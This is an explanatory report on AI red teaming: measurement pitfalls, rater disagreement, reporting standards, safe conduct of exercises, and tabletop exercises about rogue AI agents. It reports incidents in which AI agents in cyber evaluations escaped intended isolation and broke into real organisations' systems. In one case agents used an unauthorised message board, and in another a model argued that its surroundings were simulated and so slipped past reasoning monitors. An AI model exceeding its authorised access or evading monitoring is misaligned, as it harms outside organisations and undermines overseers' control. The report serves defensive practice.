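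The success rate also depends on the cut-off. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or above counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 per cent. The judge catches 90 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its safe replies (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60). For the second system, it catches 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of safe replies (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46). To detect this difference in the judge's errors, someone has to check a sample of its decisions for each system separately.

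A rate also leaves out how bad the failures were. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's actions on a seven-level scale by whether they can be undone, whether they reach another party and whether they give the agent more privileges. Under one defence, the attack success rate was zero, but information still leaked to another party through a tool the defence didn't filter. The email agent could have the same problem if its new address check covered attachments but let the agent paste the contract into the body of a reply.

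The most useful comparison for the software firm is between the agent before and after its repair, using the same messages, mailboxes, number of attempts and judge. The firm can't learn much from comparing its rate with one in a rival's brochure.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many problems remain undiscovered. Suppose two teams search identical copies of the agent. One finds 20 problems and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found half of all the problems, its 15 findings imply a total of 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams have found 25 (20 + 15 − 10), so they have missed about five.

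*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this approach in ordinary software. Code reviewers find weaknesses and leave them unfixed, and a second team then tries to find them again. AI red teams don't seem to have adopted it. The firm could try it on a frozen copy of the agent while the lead engineer repairs the real one.

The estimate assumes that the agent doesn't change between searches, the teams work independently, all problems are about equally easy to find, and people can tell when two findings are the same problem. Red teams often break these assumptions. *STAR* (2024) notes that testers tend towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. This makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. If the agent had another 40 problems that neither team had the skill to find, the three counts and the estimate of 30 would stay the same. Teams with different specialities may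 have almost no findings in common, which makes the estimate too high.

Whether two findings match is also a matter of opinion. Fake notices from IT and from the finance director might count as one problem or two. If the firm decided that only six of the ten matches were real, the estimate would rise from 30 to 50. A large overlap is therefore weak grounds for ending the tests, though a small one is still a good reason to continue them.

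Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, which is more useful for deciding when to stop testing. The classic Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tasks. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 300 tasks, the chance is about 2 per cent.

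However, a developer who recalculates after every task and stops when the number looks low will stop too early more often than the statistics imply. Li and colleagues provide an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. On recorded sessions of coding agents, it was also tighter than the standard bounds they tried. The basic method needs independent tasks drawn from the mix the system will handle in use, and every version needs a rule for when two failures count as the same. The method would suit the pilot department's ordinary mail much better than a red team's attacks.

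### When raters disagree

All of these calculations depend on people agreeing about what counts as a failure, and they often don't. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Four raters in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reached only 0.32 on how successful attacks had been. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests for harms to disabled people, average kappa was 0.31 for whether a reply was harmful. Agreement was lower still in *Farsight* (2024), where raters assessed harms that people had only imagined, with a kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

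Experts disagree too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians had an agreement score of 0.47 on whether replies showed appropriate uncertainty. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated replies about mental health, and only about 27 per cent of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the replies. They disagreed most about the replies with the highest stakes. Their disagreement was systematic because they used different clinical frameworks, so an average of their ratings could describe a view that none of them held.

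Some disagreements come from a lack of knowledge, and an expert can help resolve them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that ratings of equally dangerous prompts varied by up to 100 points depending on the wording, and suggests that people without technical knowledge respond to surface features. Other disagreements are about values, as with the risks Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive", such as hate speech. People dispute the definition and danger of these risks, so another expert may only add another opinion. Feffer and colleagues contrast them with "consentive" risks, such as leaking private data, which nobody wants in any context.

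The simplest way to keep disagreement visible is to report the disputed cases separately. The raters in *DisaBench* judged 525 pairs of prompts and replies. They agreed on 382 pairs and found 17.5 per cent of those harmful. They disagreed on the other 143, and a fifth rater judged 57 of these harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6 per cent. The overall rate would have been about 13 per cent if all the disputed pairs had been harmless and 40 per cent if all had been harmful. That range is more informative than 23.6 per cent alone. The raters also ranked categories of harm in almost the same order despite disagreeing on how severe each was, so a report could rely on the order more than on the scores.

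It also matters where on the scale people disagree. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), participants most often disagreed on whether a reply was a complete refusal or a harmless answer, which makes little practical difference. For one model, though, more than a fifth of the disagreement was at the most harmful end of the scale.

Replacing people with AI judges mostly hides the problem. All four AI judges in the medical study were more lenient than the stricter clinician. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that each model was reasonably consistent, but the models disagreed with one another about what was safe, and adding more judges didn't guarantee a reliable result.

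For the email agent, one entry in the report might read: "The agent told a stranger that a grievance file exists. The personnel officer rates the severity as high because the employee could face retaliation, and the lawyer agrees. The security engineer rates it as low because no file left the company. The disagreement is unresolved." Whoever decides on the release can then weigh the reasons, which would be lost if the report gave only a rating of "medium".

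### What a report must contain

Feffer and colleagues wrote a list of questions for red-team reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) later consulted 23 experts and published a more detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. It is designed for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but most of it also applies to red-team exercises. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about what developers leave out, such as unreported tests on earlier versions. The table combines these proposals with the problems described above.

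| The report should state | An outsider can then check |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, the safeguards switched on, and any later changes | Whether the result applies to the released product |
| The threat model, and the risks the team did not test | Whether silence about a risk means safety or no testing |
| Who the testers were, who chose them, and their time, tools and access | Whether a real attacker could do more |
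| The definition of a failure, with borderline cases | Whether the team counted harmless replies or missed harmful ones |
| The number of goals and attempts, including failed attempts, and whether testers adapted | What any attack success rate means |
| Who or what judged the results, with the judge's instructions, version, cut-off and error rate | Whether another judge would reach a different conclusion |
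| Agreement between raters, and the disputed cases | How much depends on one person's view |
| What people could do without the AI system | Whether the system adds to the risk |
| Each serious finding, its repair, the retest and what remains open | Whether the exercise made the product safer |
| What the developer withheld, why, and who has seen it | Whether anyone independent has checked the missing part |

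Reports rarely compare red-team results with what people could do without the system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red teams for usually stopping once harmful content appears, without asking what a motivated person could have achieved with an ordinary web search. To make this comparison for the email agent, the firm could send the fake IT notice to 20 employees who answer their own mail. If 12 of them sent the contract, the agent would be about as easy to fool as the staff, but it would still need the repair.

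Secrecy is sometimes justified because a full account of an attack can help future attackers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. They also want developers to report what evidence would have changed the conclusions, how long people had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed with the interpretation.

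### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that AI red teaming comes close to security theater when companies and governments offer it as an answer to every risk. Security theater makes people feel safe without making them much safer. All six exercises they examined found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only three resulted in public examples of what went wrong. Developers often described their fixes in too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the problems were gone. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest. An internal team may never recommend stopping a release, and an external team that would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

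Majumdar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings and verifies the fixes.

The best reply is that in every case Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. It can also lead to repairs. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past the ban on sexual images by describing things that only look similar, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Going ahead with all six models doesn't prove that the exercises were for show, because the repairs may have been good enough, but outsiders can't judge that without a retest.

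Other replies are less convincing. Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the scepticism with Microsoft's experience of many exercises, which is good evidence that red teams find problems but not that companies act on them. Ahmad and colleagues point to the independence of external testers, but only list details that a developer "might choose" to disclose. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* presents public exercises as an answer to the complaint that in-house teams are too uniform and know too much about the product. Such exercises do bring in different people, but the report from the one at CAMLIS was apparently never published.

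Guidance on reporting has clearly improved since 2024, but there is much less evidence that the reports themselves have improved. In 2026 *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* still found that many exercises produced only terse summaries with little detail on methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 21 per cent for the transparency of its results, partly because it had promised to publish only its performance on public benchmarks. Academic reporting isn't much better. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

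OpenAI's July 2026 account of GPT-Red is a mixed case because it gives success rates but not the number of attempts behind them. Nobody seems to have scored the same developers' reports year by year, so it's unclear whether this is typical. Until someone does, readers can check each new report for a serious finding, the change it led to and the result of the retest.

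## Preventing harm from the exercise itself

The software firm's red team uses invented mailboxes and clients, but the exercise could still cause real harm. If the lawyer makes up a supplier whose web address belongs to a real business, and the test copy of the email agent can send mail over the internet, it may ask a stranger for a password. The testers may also spend days reading material that upsets them, and by Friday they will have a working method for stealing files. The firm should write rules to address these risks before the first session.

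In 2026, models from several AI developers broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. These evaluations are similar to red-team exercises, except that the model acts as the attacker. Testers often switch off a product's usual safeguards to see what the model can do, so safety depends heavily on the test environment.

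### One contractor and several developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, had built the evaluations, which required the models to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have exposed the problem sooner.

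The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI announced an incident of its own, and found all three by the next day in a review of 141,006 past runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The review missed a case from January, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation.

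On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's service during a test by the contractor Irregular. According to Reuters (2026), Meta attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. Irregular later said it had notified the affected developers in late July, so Meta seems to have gone public within about two weeks. It is less clear how long the breach had gone unnoticed before that.

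Google confirmed on 18 September, after a newspaper report, that its Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular had told Google about this at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need to disclose the incident publicly because the model had done no damage. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised a real company, and that Irregular has since changed its testing processes.

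Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had picked a fictional company name that matched a little-known real domain, and that their background check missed the match. Models targeted the real domain in only a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps. The firm typically had 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results. Irregular has since disabled the evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment.

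Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario and says the incidents are not materially separate. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. One critic told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", and more than one organisation had to repair its systems.

### A test that OpenAI ran itself

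In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during evaluations that involved no contractor. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they shared an internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors did not run on these evaluations.

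OpenAI staff saw several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an unauthorised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but according to OpenAI, the on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders handling the incident had not understood why the message board mattered.

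The agents were back online the next day, and they broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then it had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after its on-call staff had let the evaluation continue. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

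OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation where its more capable models use tools. Staff receive severe alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would perform in a different one.

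### Authorisation and targets

A written authorisation names the testers, the system and version, the dates, the permitted targets and the forbidden actions. It protects testers as well as outsiders, because attacking a computer system without permission can be a crime. Each target's owner has to consent, so the software firm can authorise attacks on its own agent but not on the company that hosts its mail.

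Someone senior should sign off on the exercise. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends this in a set of ten voluntary practices for testing and training highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

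An AI agent also needs the list of targets. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents defined which systems were in scope. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and may encourage a model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

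Invented names need checking before every run, because someone may have registered a matching address since the previous run. The software firm can avoid this by using addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a way around its limits. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

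### Isolation, monitoring and the power to stop

Someone who did not build the test environment should check that it is isolated. In the email agent's case, the outside security tester can try to send a message from the test copy to an account she controls. If the message arrives, the exercise doesn't start. She should also check any service that the copy shares with other systems, since OpenAI blocked its agents' direct internet access but left an indirect route. She has to repeat the check after every repair or change of settings.

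Some tests need a real internet connection to be realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, and the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of them. If a test needs a live connection, its authorisation should explain why and list the allowed destinations.

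Live monitoring is difficult in a cyber evaluation because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. The monitor therefore needs the list of permitted targets. It should check the model's actions as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tested its monitors on past incidents, those that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the models' reasoning missed one of the most serious cases, because the model had argued persuasively that everything around it was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. The email agent needs only an alarm that goes off when a message is addressed to anyone outside the test.

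One named person, with a deputy, must be able to stop the test without asking permission. The written triggers for stopping should include any contact with an outsider, the appearance of real personal data and a failure of the monitoring. It is safest to stop first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm usually wastes a few hours of testing. A different person should approve the restart, preferably someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

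The firm shouldn't copy its triggers from the American agencies' definition of a "control incident". As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, that definition leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, because the agencies treat them as instructed. The email agent's red team is mainly testing prompt injection.

### When a contractor runs the test

Irregular's mistakes don't remove the developers' responsibility. A developer chooses the contractor, supplies the model and decides whether to switch off its safeguards, while the organisations at risk have no say in this. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". When Meta emphasised the contractor's error, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) objected and published a letter to the company calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are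 this high". Anthropic's approach is better for outsiders because they then know whom to contact, and the contract can still settle who pays.

The contract should also specify who checks the isolation, who watches the run, and how quickly each side must report a problem. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a customer should be able to find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its test. That requires the contractor to keep a record of each run's configuration. Irregular adds that both sides should agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which may contain a third party's passwords.

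### Telling outsiders

If a test reaches an outsider's systems or data, the organisation running it should contact the outsider directly as soon as it has stopped the test and preserved the evidence. The outsider needs to know when the access happened, which systems and data were involved, what has happened to any copies, and whom to call. It helps to draft this notice before the exercise, with blanks for the facts.

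Public disclosure is more contentious. Google argued that it had no need to publish because there was no damage. That argument has some force, since the three companies knew and publicity might have embarrassed them. But other developers can learn from a disclosure that names no victims. Anthropic found its own incidents only because OpenAI had published one. The American agencies recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, and ask organisations to report near-misses to the government voluntarily. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive complains that the guidance is written for organisations that test agents, although the victims were not testing any.

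### Harm to testers

Red-team work can involve repeated exposure to descriptions of abuse, violence or self-harm. Much of the evidence on the effects of such exposure comes from content moderators, who review material for online platforms. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues surveyed moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024). Those who more often saw distressing material reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues. A single survey can't prove that the material caused the distress, but it is a good reason to limit red-teamers' exposure.

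Testers also have to produce some of the harmful material themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the work of actors and therapists, and argues that taking on a harmful role creates its own mental health needs. Someone who spends a day persuading a chatbot to encourage suicide may feel guilty as well as upset.

The effects on testers are not always bad. Testers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* generally said they enjoyed the work. They had been warned about the content and advised to stay within their own tolerance. But they had chosen the work and were answering questions from the company that paid them.

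Few safeguards have been tested, but *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial among working reviewers. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, while blurring them completely made the job hard to do. For text, an organiser can let people refuse a topic without giving a reason, rotate the worst tasks, set a daily limit and pay for time rather than for the number of failures found. Testers should have access to a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager. At the software firm, a personnel officer who has just handled a real harassment case shouldn't have to invent one for the exercise.

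### Handling dangerous findings

A finding can be dangerous if it contains a method others could copy or someone's private data. The organiser should decide before the exercise who may read such findings and where to store them. The person making the fix needs the full method. Those deciding whether to release the system need to know the possible harm, how often the attack worked and whether the fix stopped it, but they seldom need the exact wording of the attack.

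Restricting access to the details of a method must not hide the problem itself. At OpenAI, one team knew about certain behaviour in May, but the leaders of the July response did not understand its importance. Every serious finding should therefore appear in a shared register with a short description and an owner, even if only three people can open the full record.

Whoever can fix a flaw should be the first outsider to hear about it. OpenAI reported one on 6 July to JFrog, which develops the software behind the shared service, and later helped check the repairs. If the email agent's weakness comes from the underlying model, the firm should tell the model's supplier, because other customers may have the same problem. The two can agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair but doesn't let the supplier delay indefinitely.

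Independent investigators can sometimes review material that isn't public. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic also published the transcript of one incident so that others could check its analysis.

### Checklist in order of use

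| When | What to do | For the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| While planning | Get written authorisation from the owner of every target | The head of operations signs; the mail host's own servers are off limits |
| While planning | List the permitted targets and forbidden actions, and check every invented name | Invented mailboxes only, with addresses ending in ".test" |
| While planning | Agree with any contractor on checks, records, transcripts and reporting times | The outside security tester must report a problem within the hour |
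| While planning | Name the person who can stop the test, a deputy, and someone else to approve a restart | The exercise leader; the security engineer; the head of operations |
| While planning | Decide who may read dangerous findings, and draft a notice to outsiders | Full methods go to the leader and the two engineers |
| Before the first session | Warn testers about the material and let them decline topics | The personnel officer chooses which grievances to write |
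| Before every run | Have someone independent test the isolation, the alarm and the stop control | The outside tester tries to email her own account |
| During the run | Watch actions and network traffic live | An alarm sounds if a message is addressed to anyone outside the test |
| If a trigger occurs | Stop, preserve the evidence, then investigate | Freeze the test copy and its logs |
| If the test reached an outsider | Tell them directly, then decide on public disclosure | The lawyer phones and sends the prepared notice |
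| At the end of each day | Ask how testers are and change their tasks if necessary | Someone other than their manager asks |
| Before a restart | Repair the cause, repeat the isolation check and get approval | The head of operations signs again |
| After the exercise | Report flaws to whoever can fix them, set a publication date and delete private data | The model's supplier receives the disguised IT notice |

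## Designing and running a scenario exercise

The firm still doesn't know what its staff would do if the email agent leaked something despite the repair, or who is allowed to switch it off. The red team had no reason to ask who could switch it off, because its test copy came with a stop control. A scenario exercise can expose a gap like this in an afternoon, before any client's contract is at risk.

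RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise is a good one to copy because RAND published its design along with its results. In the scenario, AI agents that nobody controls attack the United States through its computer networks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. The format comes from RAND's older "The Day After..." series. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, face a crisis in two turns and advise the president. They don't have to prepare, so RAND can repeat the exercise with many kinds of people.

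### Purpose and decision

Without a clear aim, people in a tabletop exercise "end up just kind of playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", the security researcher Brian Donohue told Hurley for *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. Howard Foard, head of wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that when a client requests an exercise, he first asks why. A good answer names a weakness, such as having no strong plan for communicating in a crisis.

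The purpose of an exercise limits what it can do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises a classification of policy games by Bartels, in which an organiser can explore how experts picture a problem, compare their decisions under different conditions, look for new options, or judge what people do against a standard. The software firm can't test whether staff follow a shutdown procedure because it doesn't have one, so its first exercise can only be exploratory. RAND's exercise was also exploratory. Its researchers wanted to know what judgements people would try to make in an AI crisis, and which capabilities and plans they would wish they had.

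The organiser then picks a specific decision to rehearse, rather than a broad topic such as "AI incident response". One example is whether to switch the agent off for everyone before knowing why it leaked. Sensible people can disagree about this, because a whole department would lose its mail assistant because of one phone call.

Managers and technical staff may need different objectives. In Foard's ransomware example, technical staff practise the written procedure while someone notes each improvised step, and executives practise deciding whether to pay the ransom. He wants objectives to be measurable. For example, the firm could count the minutes until someone with the authority orders the shutdown.

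### Roles and participants

In Robot Insurgency, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Each participant represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate its past or present leaders. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the committee, and can therefore end a digression or demand a recommendation while staying in character.

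The four groups were very different, as Smith and colleagues' figures show.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
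| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The government participants came from the intelligence community and from departments including State, Treasury and Commerce, but analysts filled two-thirds of the 50 places. One person in the third run had government experience, while everyone in the fourth had some. A junior analyst who plays a cabinet member can only guess what a cabinet member would need, so a result that appeared in all four runs deserves more weight than one that appeared only in the third. RAND recruited some participants on the recommendation of people it had already invited, so they may share more assumptions than their job titles suggest.

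At the software firm, people should mostly play themselves. The firm needs to know what its own lawyer would do, and an engineer playing the lawyer could only guess. The exception is the client whose contract leaks. The supplier's account manager who joined the red team could play the client, so that someone in the room reacts angrily to the leak.

### Scenario and injects

A scenario has to be plausible enough for people to take it seriously, but it doesn't have to be likely. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a simulation for members and staff of two US House committees. The simulation began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in 2027, followed by suspected Chinese cyberattacks on American ports, railways and airports. American intelligence agencies don't believe China plans to invade Taiwan that year, but the participants could still practise deciding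 which networks to defend first.

RAND sets its scenarios 12 to 18 months ahead, although Robot Insurgency's dates, late 2025 to early 2026, were somewhat closer. Participants assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the briefing describes a change. For a crisis set in 2040, the organiser would have to invent the whole setting, and participants could easily spend their two hours arguing about it.

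In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants advise on how to respond and prevent another attack. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

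Injects add information within a turn. A useful one forces a decision or removes something that participants were relying on. A consultant who runs exercises for energy companies told Hurley that hers can be as simple as an IT chief stuck in a lift, which immediately shows whether anyone else has the authority to act. An inject that only makes things worse, such as another hundred leaked messages, may raise tension without changing the decision. The organiser should write down what each inject is meant to test and skip it if the group has already dealt with that point.

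Every page of exercise material should carry the word "exercise". In November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North America's air defence command, and American aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in under six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. A software firm's scenario could easily alarm a client if it got out in the same way. The firm should hand out its injects on paper, particularly as an AI agent may be reading the staff's email.

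### Facilitation and notes

In each turn of the RAND exercise, a subject expert briefs the group and answers questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and consequences. Participants get a list of possible responses from their fictional staff. The list saves time but may steer them towards ideas the researchers already had. The software firm could share such a list only if the discussion stalls.

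The facilitator should keep asking who would take each action and how. When someone says "we'd shut it down", everyone tends to move on as if the agent were already off. The group needs to establish who would do it, with which login and with whose permission. It also helps if people write down their first thoughts before the head of operations speaks, as in a hazard session.

RAND wrote both turns in advance, apparently without writing a different second turn for each choice participants might make in the first. This makes runs easier to compare and spares the facilitator from improvising, but participants never find out whether their first decision would have worked.

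A dedicated note-taker records the issues discussed and any capability or plan that participants want, including those they only imply. RAND analysts who watched the session later review the notes. They may catch a need that nobody stated, but they may also mistake their own view for the group's. The software firm's note-taker can use separate columns for what people said and what they seemed to imply. RAND also held seven games about "Societal Warfare" between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND's report on them, *Infinite Potential* (2026), states that note-takers used a standard template, which is an easy way to make runs comparable.

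Meeting in person is probably worth the effort. The facilitators of the strategy game Intelligence Rising found that players in the same room were often more engaged and inventive, and that the facilitators themselves could follow events more easily. They didn't measure this, but it seems plausible, since players discussing a simulated leak may be less likely to answer their real email when they are in the same room.

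### Debrief and after-action report

At the end of the second turn, RAND's facilitator asks participants to reconsider their first response. In some runs, participants also discuss what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage. If the session runs late, the organiser should cut an inject rather than the debrief, because participants rarely ask why they have no plan while they are responding to a crisis.

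The after-action report should let someone who wasn't there judge the findings. Smith and colleagues describe the scenario, the participants and how they analysed the notes. They often report how many runs an issue came up in, but seldom how many people raised it. They also say they made small changes to the scenario and the prepared options between runs, but they don't list these changes. Readers therefore can't tell whether a later group held different views or was responding to different material.

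A two-page report is enough for the software firm. It should record the decisions and how long each took, what information people lacked, any disagreement, and the text of the injects. Participants should see a draft within a few days, while they can still correct it from memory.

### What participants found missing

In Robot Insurgency, participants' preferred response depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so acting on the wrong guess could rule out the right response.

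Participants in all four runs wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks faster. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. For the email agent's users, an obvious no-regret measure is to switch the agent off, which limits the damage whether the cause is an attacker, a careless user or a faulty model.

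All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines and systems, but doubted that the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use and have the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Participants also wanted people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, though many noted that most of the talent works in the private sector. Every group discussed backups for critical infrastructure and ways to strike back at the rogue AI, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone was counting on to coordinate the response.

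Participants also lacked plans. They wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Two groups asked for a public communication plan but couldn't agree on what to say. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck systems needed to end the crisis.

In an April 2025 exercise in Washington, another group responded to unclear reports that an AI laboratory had lost control of a system. One participant said, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual", and added that it seemed impossible to write a plan covering every possible threat (Institute for Security and Technology, *Responding to the Unknown*, 2025). His second point is a reason to be wary of ending an exercise with a long list of new playbooks to write.

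European officials faced two other problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone could download and run. The government could therefore no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

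The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which was research outside the exercises, also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It shares two authors with the report on the exercises, so the two aren't fully independent. The software firm can set its own threshold in a sentence: if one confidential message reaches one wrong recipient, the duty manager may switch the agent off without asking anyone.

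The officials also depended on FlowGPT's developer for information. They had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, and the developer had reasons to play down its risks. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the state had backed a problematic product. The discussions suggested that governments need independent technical capacity and could use public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers.

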